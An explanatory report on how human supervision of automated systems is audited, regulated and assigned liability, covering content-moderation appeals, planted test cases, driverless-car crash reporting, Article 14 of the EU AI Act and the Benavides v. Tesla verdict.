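Meta has implemented 75% of the Oversight Board's more than 300 recommendations, according to Mr Branding's *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), a blog's summary of the Board's own report. That figure counts a clearer notice to users the same as a change to the software. It is also hard to tell which changes Meta would have made anyway. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* attributes a rise in notices to users partly to the Board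 and partly to regulation. Still, a single case can affect many posts. After the Board ruled on an Iranian protest post, Instagram posts containing the slogan "marg bar Khamenei" rose by 29%. The Board has since taken up its first case on disabled accounts, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*.

### Do appeals discipline the whole system?

Eder and colleagues argue that appeals can improve moderation well beyond the disputed posts. A platform can learn from a reasoned decision that its threshold is too low or its training unclear, and if it then makes fewer mistakes, it pays fewer fees. But the financial incentive looks weak. If each of the 14,989 outside disputes cost €100, all the platforms together would pay about €1.5 million for half a year. A platform that ignores a request for content may lose by default, but it can still leave the account suspended.

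Critics of appeals can argue that few people get through the process and that those who do wait too long. The Appeals Centre took 65 days on average. A Czech photographer whose picture complied with Facebook's nudity rules went to the Centre in December 2025 and got the picture back in March. The Centre's forms come in seven languages, which makes them easier to use for organisations with staff than for individuals such as a Maltese teenager. The Act also lets platforms stop handling complaints from people who repeatedly file plainly unfounded ones. YouTube imposed 1.5 million suspensions on this ground in half a year, according to Maynard, and anyone it misjudged lost a way to object.

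Platforms' own appeal systems often answer within hours, so the complaint about delay applies much more to the outside bodies. The platforms' systems reversed 17.7 million decisions in the second half of 2025, far more than any outside body could review. This volume is a strong reason to keep them, even if software makes some of the reversals.

Appeals can also prevent future mistakes, depending on what the platform does with them. In the Colombian case, each successful appeal corrected the decision on one post but left the database unchanged. A simple count of successful appeals for each database entry would have revealed the fault.

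## How can outsiders tell whether supervision works?

Counting overrides seems the obvious way to check whether supervisors do anything. But a low override rate can come from a good machine or an inattentive supervisor, and a high one from a vigilant supervisor or an anxious one. Suppose that four supervisors each check 10,000 outputs:

| Supervisor and machine | Machine's errors | Overrides | Errors caught | Needless overrides | Errors missed |
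|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, good machine | 20 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Inattentive, poor machine | 500 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 482 |
| Alert, poor machine | 500 | 500 | 450 | 50 | 50 |
| Anxious, good machine | 20 | 500 | 18 | 482 | 2 |

The override rate is 0.2% in the top two rows and 5% in the others. An auditor who rechecks only the overrides will notice the anxious supervisor, because just 18 of that supervisor's 500 overrides were justified. But the inattentive supervisor will look as good as the alert one in the top row, with 18 of 20 overrides right. The auditor can find the missed errors by sampling the outputs that supervisors let through. A random sample of 300 would contain about 14 errors for the inattentive supervisor and probably none for the alert one in the top row.

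Sampling works less well when the machine is accurate. If an inattentive supervisor missed 15 of the accurate machine's 20 errors, a sample of 300 would probably contain none of those 15. The auditor then needs a much larger sample or a way to add a known number of errors.

### What an auditor needs to know

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces harm, so an auditor needs to know what actually happened in each case, such as whether a school bus had its signals on. That information has to come from a source other than the supervisor's answer, such as full video or a second reviewer who has not seen the first decision.

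The auditor also needs to know what the supervisor saw. A wrong answer is much worse if the stop arms were clearly visible than if the picture was blurred. Aurora told Senator Markey that it starts recording as soon as a remote specialist opens the company's assistance software. May Mobility does not keep the raw data it streams to its agents, but it records their screens, which may be more useful for establishing what they saw.

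The time a reviewer spends on a decision is easy to record but can be misleading. A reviewer who confirms the removal of a two-minute video after three seconds cannot have watched it properly, but one who takes two minutes may not have watched it either.

Finally, the auditor needs to know what happened after the intervention and, ideally, what would have happened without it. When Tesla's remote operators drove cars into a fence and a barricade, the intervention itself caused the damage. Most cases are less clear. Waymo told California's utilities regulator that nobody can be certain whether a stopped car needed remote advice to proceed unless an expert reviews that stop by hand. That is a good reason not to count every request as a rescue, but experts could review a random sample of a few hundred stops.

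### Planted test cases

Airport X-ray systems give screeners threats to catch by inserting pre-recorded images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of passengers' bags, a method called threat image projection. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the inserted image.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analyzed nearly 1.2 million such tests taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. This held only when the tests were hard enough that screeners missed more than one in ten. About 2.9% of bags at this airport contained a fictional threat,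 so a screener had to inspect roughly 3,450 bags to complete 100 tests.

A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but employers should have at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for someone's job. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Buser and colleagues found described their data well, gives the reliability of a test that is *k* times as long:

new reliability = *k* × old reliability ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × old reliability)

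By this formula, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 tests and reaching 0.9 takes about 390.

The scores also predicted which screeners would do better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. This is useful support for planted tests as a measure, because an earlier study had found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

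It is less certain whether the tests make screeners better at finding real threats. They could help, because they make threats less rare and provide feedback. In a 2007 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. But a threat in 3% of bags is still rare, and the test cases in Chen and Howe's breast screening experiment changed people's caution more than their skill. Buser and colleagues did not compare screeners with and without the tests.

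Planted tests can also reward the wrong skill. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated some of the planted images as unrealistic. Such images could teach people to spot the test instead of the threat. The usual score counts only hits, so a screener who flagged every bag would get full marks. Some systems also insert whole images of harmless bags, which lets the airport measure false alarms.

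The method would suit content reviewers. Companies that pay online workers to label data have long mixed in items with known answers, and a platform could do the same with posts. If one post in 100 were a test, a reviewer who makes 1,500 decisions a week, as at the Facebook contractor's site in Phoenix, would complete 100 tests in about seven weeks. Platforms say publicly that they mostly recheck real decisions, which measures agreement with an auditor. Planted posts would have much the same weakness for sarcasm or slang, because someone still has to decide the right answer.

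None of the seven driverless vehicle companies that replied to Markey described planting tests among live requests. Instead, they recheck real requests. Tesla's team leads, for example, audit random requests and judge whether the operator acted correctly. Waymo already trains its assistants on recordings of real events, so it could presumably put a recording of a school bus in the live queue and discard the answer. This would take some of the assistants' time, and the company would have to suspend the tests during an emergency such as the San Francisco blackout. Drivers are harder to test because placing a hazard such as a stationary lorry on a motorway would be dangerous.

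### Federal crash reports

For vehicles on American roads, the main public evidence comes from an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. It requires named companies to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules, which the agency relaxed in 2025:

| Type of crash | Partial automation | Automated driving system |
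|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | No report | Report within five days |
| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle did the striking | No report | Report the following month |

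The 30-second window in federal crash data matters because supervisors often take over just before a crash. Tesla's own safety statistics use five seconds, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026). If a driver takes over from Full Self-Driving six seconds before an impact and fails to prevent it, the crash counts as automated in the federal data but not in Tesla's. NHTSA kept the longer window to allow for the handover and for confusion about who was driving, although it will include some crashes that were entirely the driver's fault.

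NHTSA describes the crash reports as an early warning of defects, and they are poorly suited to comparing companies. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies do not have to give their mileage or number of vehicles, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. A carmaker that receives little data from its cars may never learn of some crashes, and can look safer than one that receives more.

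The reports are even less informative about supervision, because they leave out successful interventions. They also leave out harm without a collision, such as when a car illegally passes a school bus or blocks an ambulance without crashing. In July 2026, NHTSA's head said companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Two months earlier, the agency declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra burden on companies. It also rejected independent verification of the reports, partly because verification would delay them.

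### Tesla's withheld narratives

Each report combines coded fields, such as speed and the object struck, with a written account of what happened. A company can ask NHTSA to keep that account confidential, although it may be the only part that mentions a human supervisor. Tesla was the only operator of driverless vehicles that withheld every account. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (February 2026) reported the number of crashes, but outsiders could not tell whether remote staff had been driving in any of them.

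Tesla had argued that disclosure would cause it financial harm. In May 2026 it refiled its old reports with the accounts included, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* summarised them. They covered July 2025 to March 2026, and every car had a safety monitor on board:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user ran into the Tesla | 8 |
| The software hit a stationary object, such as a chain or a pole | 5 |
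| A remote operator drove into a stationary object | 2 |
| A dog ran into the car's path | 1 |
| A tyre burst and then touched a kerb | 1 |

Secrecy had therefore hidden both evidence in Tesla's favour and two failures of human supervision, neither of which could be inferred from the crash count alone. The accounts still don't show how often a safety monitor prevented a crash, which anyone deciding whether to remove the monitors would want to know.

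Tesla's change of policy did not cover partial automation. A month later, Senator Markey's office complained that the company was still redacting details of crashes involving Full Self-Driving, and asked NHTSA why it allowed this. The agency keeps such information confidential until its chief counsel rules on the company's claim of confidentiality, so it could in principle reject the claim.

### What California's measures reward

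California used to require companies testing driverless cars to report disengagements. These were occasions when the technology failed, or when safety required a test driver to take control or someone to switch the automation off. In April 2026 the state replaced these reports with several others. A briefing for the California State Assembly describes the change but doesn't give the Department of Motor Vehicles' reason for it.

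The old measure covered only vehicles with testing permits, so it left out Waymo's commercial service, by far the largest in the state. Companies could also interpret it differently and improve their figures by choosing easier roads. In 2020 Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, publicly dismissed it as a way to judge whether a driverless car was ready. A worse flaw for supervision was that every cautious takeover by a test driver made the company look less capable.

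| Measure | What the company reports | What it may reward |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements (until 2026) | Switching off the automation after a failure or for safety | Easy roads, and test drivers who wait longer before taking over |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stuck in an active lane until someone retrieves or drives it | Keeping lanes clear, but also moving a car before anyone has checked the scene |
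| System failures | A test driver taking over because of a malfunction | Reliable equipment, and a narrow idea of what counts as a malfunction |
| Hard braking (testing only) | Sudden slowing on roads with limits of 35 mph or more | Smooth driving, but also braking too gently for a real hazard |

Suppose a car with no equipment fault plans to turn across a cyclist's path, and the test driver grabs the wheel. The old rule counted that override. The new one appears to count it only if the company regards the bad plan as a system failure, so the record may omit some of a supervisor's most valuable interventions. A measure based on immobilisation reports, by contrast, penalises cars for standing in a lane. That encourages pulling over, which the Cruise car was trying to do when it dragged a pedestrian.

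The new rules still improve coverage. Except for the braking reports, they apply to commercial services as well as tests, and they require total mileage, so rates can be calculated. Previously, the department learned about stranded cars only from social media and the news. It still relies on companies to tell it about some traffic violations. Since 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice, but the company has to forward it to the department, normally within 72 hours, and the police do not have to send a copy.

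### The audit of Waymo's remote assistance

No company publishes how often its vehicles receive remote help. May Mobility told Markey that such figures could mislead because companies define them differently, and Waymo said that they would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. A regulator could solve both problems by setting a common definition and collecting the figures in confidence. Even then, the rate would show only how often the cars need help. To judge how good the help is, outsiders would also need to know the share of wrong answers for each type of request.

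In November 2025 Waymo (2025) announced an audit of its remote assistance programme by TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. This is the closest thing so far to an outside check. The auditors reviewed the training and how staff applied it, and watched operations at a site for several days. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, they also checked whether the work was remote assistance and not remote driving. They concluded that Waymo's policies and practices followed the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's best practice on remote assistance.

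That standard comes from the industry. Aurora, a member of the consortium, says it "led the charge" to define remote assistance there. Companies that do the work know the most about it, so this is a reasonable way to write a first standard, but it also means the industry helped decide what its auditors would look for.

In its announcement, Waymo reported the auditors' favourable conclusion but not how many sessions they examined, how many answers were wrong or what they thought needed improvement. Outsiders therefore have good reason to believe that Waymo has a training programme and follows it, but little idea how accurate its assistants are. Without an error rate, outsiders cannot tell whether the wrong answer about the Austin school bus two months later was a rare lapse.

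TÜV SÜD also audited how Waymo manages its safety case, the structured argument that its cars are safe enough to drive without a person. It found that the process met an international standard and another of the consortium's best practices. This audit too checked the process, and a company can maintain its argument carefully while its software has an undiscovered fault. Waymo was installing the repair for cars that drove past school buses that same month.

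### Audits and records of content moderation

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors can demand access to data and premises, and they give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to respond to the recommendations and must justify any it does not follow. The platform later publishes the audit report, but can remove confidential information.

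The audits cover the rule that staff must supervise decisions on complaints, so they could in principle expose supervision that is only nominal. Auditors would learn much more by giving reviewers test complaints with deliberately wrong recommendations than by confirming that reviewers exist and have training. The legal scholar Daphne Keller argued in 2024 that audits push platforms towards moderation that is easy to count and document, which may not be the same as good judgement about speech.

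The Act protects auditors' independence in several ways. Their fee cannot depend on the result, they cannot have sold the platform related consultancy in the previous year, and they cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But the platform still chooses and pays them. Meta's first auditor under the Act was EY, which also audits Meta's financial accounts. In 2021, while the Act was still a proposal, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned that auditors could become too dependent on a small number of very wealthy clients. This risk is not proof of bias, but it is a good reason to publish the auditors' tests as well as their opinions.

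Researchers can use the Act's public database of moderation decisions without the platforms' permission. Each record gives the type of restriction, the reason for it, and whether the decision was fully, partly or not at all automated. The "partly" label covers both a reviewer who studies a post for five minutes and one who approves a removal in two seconds. The records don't include the post itself, so they aren't enough on their own to check whether a decision was right. The database also omits harmful posts that the platform left up.

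Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the platforms' own reports and found that even the basic labels are unreliable. Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues studied 131 million records from the database's early months and concluded in 2024 that its design left platforms too much discretion over what they disclosed. The database is most useful for catching a platform that contradicts itself, but a regulator or an auditor still has to find out which version is true.

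### Who is in a position to check?

People who can see most of a supervisor's work tend to depend on the company, while independent outsiders usually see less or arrive later:

| Who checks | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal quality team | Routine cases, recordings and staff | Low, since it works for the company |
| Paid auditor | Broad, within an agreed or legal scope | Moderate, since the company usually chooses and pays it |
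| Regulator | Company reports, and more if it demands them | High, but it often relies on the company's data |
| Accident investigator | Very detailed, for a few cases | High, with no product or rule of its own to defend |

Only internal teams can check supervisors every day, and they can correct a mistake before it becomes a pattern. But they may have little reason to look closely, as Uber's failure to review its camera footage suggests. The detailed and embarrassing reports that Cruise commissioned show that paid outsiders can do better when the company releases their work in full.

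Regulators can compare companies and demand figures that no company would volunteer, such as how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars had encountered, but the public may never see the answers. Accident investigators publish far more, as the NTSB did after the Tempe crash. But they examine very few events, and only after something has gone wrong, so they cannot estimate how often supervisors fail in normal operation.

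A company could run planted tests while a regulator chose the cases and scored the answers, which would combine the company's access with the regulator's independence. Governments, police forces and airports already test airport security in a similar way, by sending people through checkpoints with real prohibited items and recording whether the screeners find them.

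## What does the law require, and who is liable when supervision fails?

Most laws require a company to appoint human supervisors and give them the means to do the job, but few require it to show that those supervisors prevent harm. Most also leave courts to divide liability after an accident. The most general requirement is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, but it isn't in force yet and won't apply directly to driverless cars or factory robots.

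### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category made up of certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses such as hiring. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

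- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Most of this list concerns what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. It sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of machines per person, and a provider could hardly set either for every customer. Article 26 therefore requires the organisation that uses the system, the "deployer", to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

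The requirement about automation bias is unusual because laws rarely name a psychological tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the bias. The provider has to make awareness possible, but much of the bias comes from the deployer's workplace, for example from targets that reward quick agreement. Awareness is also hard to enforce and may not help much, since Skitka's students knew that their automated aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A provider could therefore satisfy an inspector with warnings that don't change anyone's decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to current research on the bias, which would give inspectors more concrete criteria.

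The wording on stopping is better. A humanoid robot that collapses when someone cuts its power has halted, but not in a safe state.

Article 14 sets its strictest rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because Skitka's pairs did no better than individuals. But police, border and asylum authorities, who are among the most likely users, are exempt where the law treats the rule as disproportionate.

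### When Article 14 starts and what it reaches

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it just before that date because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a company sells the first copy of a hiring tool to a private employer in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting Article 14 until it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from rebuilding old products but also gives them a reason to put off improvements.

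Whether Article 14 of the AI Act applies to a product depends on which other EU law covers that product. Annex I lists these laws in two sections. Products in Section A must meet the AI Act's requirements directly, although the Commission may relax them where the product's own law protects people equally well. For products in Section B, the requirements apply only through changes to the product's own law. *Annex I* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that road vehicles were always in Section B and that the 2026 amendments moved machinery there too.

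| System | Main source of oversight rules | Start of the AI Act's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring software | Article 14 | 2 December 2027 |
| Surgical robot whose AI needs outside safety approval | Article 14 | 2 August 2028 |
| Factory robot | Machinery Regulation | Equivalent rules due by 2 August 2028 |
| Driverless car | Vehicle-approval and national traffic law | Equivalent rules promised "in due course" |
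| Content moderation | Digital Services Act | Article 14 does not normally apply |

Content moderation is not on the Act's list of sensitive uses. For AI built into the largest platforms, regulators will start with the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires. The AI Act's list does include software that monitors and evaluates workers, so a platform that used AI to score its reviewers might have to meet Article 14 for the scoring software but not for the classifier the reviewers are checking.

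### Duties that apply to vehicles and machinery

Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles requires each vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the automated driving system and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The supervisor must respond when the vehicle signals a problem and must contact the passengers if the vehicle has stopped in a minimal risk condition, but does not have to watch continuously. A 2022 ordinance requires supervisors to have a driving licence and an engineering or technician's qualification.

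This is much like the remote assistance that American companies provide, except that a named person has legal duties. German law also requires the vehicle to check the supervisor's instructions and to stop safely instead of carrying out a manoeuvre that would endanger people. A rule like that might have kept the Waymo car in Austin behind the school bus, but only if the car could detect the danger itself.

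Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 places its main duties on companies. Each approved vehicle must have a developer that serves as its "authorised self-driving entity" and remains responsible for how it drives. If a journey has nobody on board who could take over, a licensed operator must oversee it and deal with problems such as breakdowns. The government plans to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

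If someone sits at the controls, the Act calls that person the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. This immunity ends if the car asks the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. The user-in-charge stays responsible for matters unrelated to the driving, such as insurance and children's seat belts. Someone using partial automation gets no immunity, because the law still regards them as the driver.

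California's 2026 rules set licence and training requirements for remote staff, and a remote driver needs a licence of the right class for the vehicle. In the United States, federal regulators generally set standards for vehicles while states license drivers, so the qualifications of remote staff have mostly been left to the states.

For autonomous machines that move around a workplace, such as driverless forklifts, the EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, is stricter than any of these laws. The machine must have a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation and warns of danger. The supervisor may use this function only to start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see the area, directly or through cameras. The machine must not run when the function is off. A warehouse owner can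 meet these rules far more easily than a taxi company with thousands of cars on public streets, which may explain why no vehicle law is as strict.

All these laws focus more on who must be available than on how often that person must make the right decision. For example, a German technical supervisor could hold the required degree and answer every request within seconds, but still approve the wrong manoeuvre.

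### Green's case against requiring human oversight

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring a supervisor who can't do the job may be worse than requiring none. Of the 41 policies he surveyed from several countries, some restricted decisions made entirely by software, some required that staff keep the discretion to overrule it, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful", for example through training or explanations.

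Green cites research on automation bias suggesting that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, and argues that the policies therefore do little to prevent harm. But a person's presence makes a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency may adopt software it would otherwise have had to reject. When that software causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who failed to correct it.

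Uber's test programme in Tempe is a good example from outside government. Uber let the software hold back emergency braking partly because an operator was present, but the operator's presence did not make up for the weak system.

Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public would then have a chance to review and approve that justification before the agency could go ahead. If the evidence showed that people could not oversee the algorithm as proposed, the agency would have to change the system or abandon it.

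### Replies to Green

Supervisors sometimes correct machines, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County did, so a policy that preserves their discretion can prevent some errors. Green's evidence is strongest for people who check recommendations quickly and have little information of their own. It is also hard to test whether oversight rules make flawed systems more acceptable, because nobody knows which systems agencies would have dropped without them.

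Advance approval also has practical limits. A fleet's software may change every few weeks, as Waymo's did before the first school bus incidents, and publicly reviewing each version would delay fixes as well as new faults. A regulator could instead require new evidence only when an update changes what supervisors have to do.

Johann Laux accepts that human supervisors are unreliable and would design institutions to account for this. *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares supervisors to elected officials, whom democracies constrain because they may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Laux proposes six principles. Supervisors should justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and decide collectively where possible. No single body should hold all the power. The people affected should be able to challenge the outcome, and the process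 should be visible to outsiders.

In content moderation, this could mean rotating reviewers between teams, having two people judge difficult posts independently, and giving authors a real chance to appeal. Reviewers should have to justify a random sample of all their decisions, because having to justify only their overrides would make it easier to agree with the software.

Laux also distinguishes oversight that is part of making a decision, such as a reviewer approving a removal, from oversight that corrects a decision already made, such as a driver grabbing the wheel. Collective decisions suit reviewers but are impossible for a driver, so Green's demand for evidence before launch seems more useful for cars than most of Laux's checks.

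### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly protect a complex system's reputation by absorbing the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over what happened.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators misjudged the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, which made it worse. Early accounts emphasised their mistakes, although the information on the panel was misleading.

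The idea describes a pattern but doesn't settle who deserves blame in a particular case. Some operators could have prevented the harm and failed to, as in Tempe, where prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. Assigning blame fairly requires considering what the operator could see and do, as well as who built the system.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. According to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the Tahoe then struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

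McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family. Their case against Tesla went to trial in Miami on claims that the car's design was defective and Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The court had already rejected claims of faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, according to Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025).

The plaintiffs said the car should have had a restriction that kept Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. They also argued that Autopilot had detected the Tahoe without warning McGee, as Fortune (2025) reported during the trial. Tesla told drivers in its manuals to be ready to intervene at all times, but in a 2016 video it said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" (quoted in Marquette University Law School's *Tesla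 to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*).

In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* gives the total compensation as about $129 million, of which Tesla owes its third, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tesla's share of compensation for the Benavides estate | $19.5 million |
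| Tesla's share of compensation for Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| Total owed by Tesla | $242.6 million |

Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

The jury gave McGee most of the blame but made Tesla liable for about three-quarters of all the money it awarded. If the moral crumple zone had worked as Elish describes, McGee would have taken all the blame. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and could have stopped the car by looking up and braking, so he is not a clear example of an operator without control. The crashes in which a Tesla on Full Self-Driving suddenly moved off from a red light may fit Elish's idea better, because even an attentive driver would have had little time to react.

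Evidence also affected the outcome. Electrek reports that in October 2025 Judge Beth Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. A driver blamed for a crash usually depends on the manufacturer for the record of what the car did. If the manufacturer withholds it, a court may see only the driver's mistake.

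### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups support Tesla. The Chamber's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the three missing features were not standard in 2019 and that no car on sale would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for hazards outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. On this view, the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety feature without others, and other companies will respond by offering fewer safety features.

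The point about false alarms is reasonable, but the claim about industry standards is weaker. From 2017 General Motors sold a Cadillac whose hands-free system worked only on mapped motorways and used a camera to check the driver's gaze, so two of the three features were available, though unusual. The warning about innovation also depends on which technology companies would hold back. Losing automatic emergency braking would lead to more deaths, but the evidence that partial automation prevents crashes is much weaker.

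The punitive damages may be more vulnerable. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish and that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court on 9 July to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive award to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The limit would reduce the punitive award from $200 million to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. The current award is already well under three times the full $129 million in compensation, however.

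Few similar cases reach a jury. In September 2026, Tesla settled a lawsuit over a 2023 crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine on a California motorway at about 70 mph, killing the driver. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the terms are confidential and that Tesla usually settles such cases shortly before trial. Settlements pay families sooner, but the public learns less about what went wrong.

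### Who should pay?

Blaming a party does most good when that party could have prevented the harm. Supervisors, operating companies and manufacturers control different things, so making each of them liable encourages different behaviour:

| Who is liable | What they control | What liability encourages | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Their own attention and actions | Staying alert | Needless stops, and no pressure to fix the design |
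| Operating company | Staffing, training, shifts, and where machines run | Enough capable supervisors | Hiding mistakes or blaming the supplier |
| Manufacturer | Design, warnings and checks on users | Safer default behaviour | Withdrawing useful features, and less careful users |

Dividing liability by fault can give manufacturers too little incentive to make cars safer. Suppose a carmaker could fit a gaze camera to a million cars for $100 each, and the cameras would prevent crashes causing $240 million of harm, more than twice their cost. If the carmaker pays for only a third of the harm, it would spend $100 million to save $80 million, so it has no financial reason to fit them. The drivers who bear the other two-thirds cannot redesign the car. Buyers and insurers might pay extra for a safer car if they could tell how much safer it was. Punitive damages can also give the carmaker enough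 reason to fit the cameras, but not very predictably when most cases end in a confidential settlement.

Making the manufacturer pay for everything gives drivers less reason to watch the road, since they never face any consequences. This is mainly a problem for partial automation, where safety still depends on the driver. It matters little for robotaxis, whose passengers have nothing to supervise.

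Germany and Britain largely separate compensation from blame. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper, often the operating company, must compensate victims even if nobody was careless, and must carry insurance that also covers the technical supervisor. The supervisor is personally liable only if at fault. In Britain, an insurer pays the victims when a self-driving car causes an accident, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Under both systems, victims do not have to prove whose mistake it was, and a remote worker is less likely to be financially ruined by one wrong answer. However, a routine insurance claim may reveal little about why supervision failed.

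When one company builds the software, owns the cars and employs the remote staff, as Waymo largely does, it has less opportunity to pass the cost of compensating victims to someone else. Koopman's proposal to hold the manufacturer responsible when its software acts on bad advice would then change little about who pays, though it would protect the remote assistant who gave the advice. The proposal would matter more for driverless lorries, where one firm may supply the driving system and another run the fleet.

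The law mostly gives social media platforms reason to remove too much rather than too little. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can become liable for illegal material if it knows about the material and does not remove it promptly. Wrongly removing a lawful post seldom has consequences for the platform beyond handling a complaint. A cautious platform therefore has reason to set low thresholds for removal and tell reviewers to remove doubtful posts, although regulators can fine it for careless moderation. Reviewers rarely face legal liability, but they can lose their jobs over low accuracy scores.

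A Florida bill would have limited manufacturers' liability for advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can reintroduce it.

By contrast, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A company in Tesla's position would have a strong reason to produce its crash data, and a driver would have a better chance of showing what the car did.
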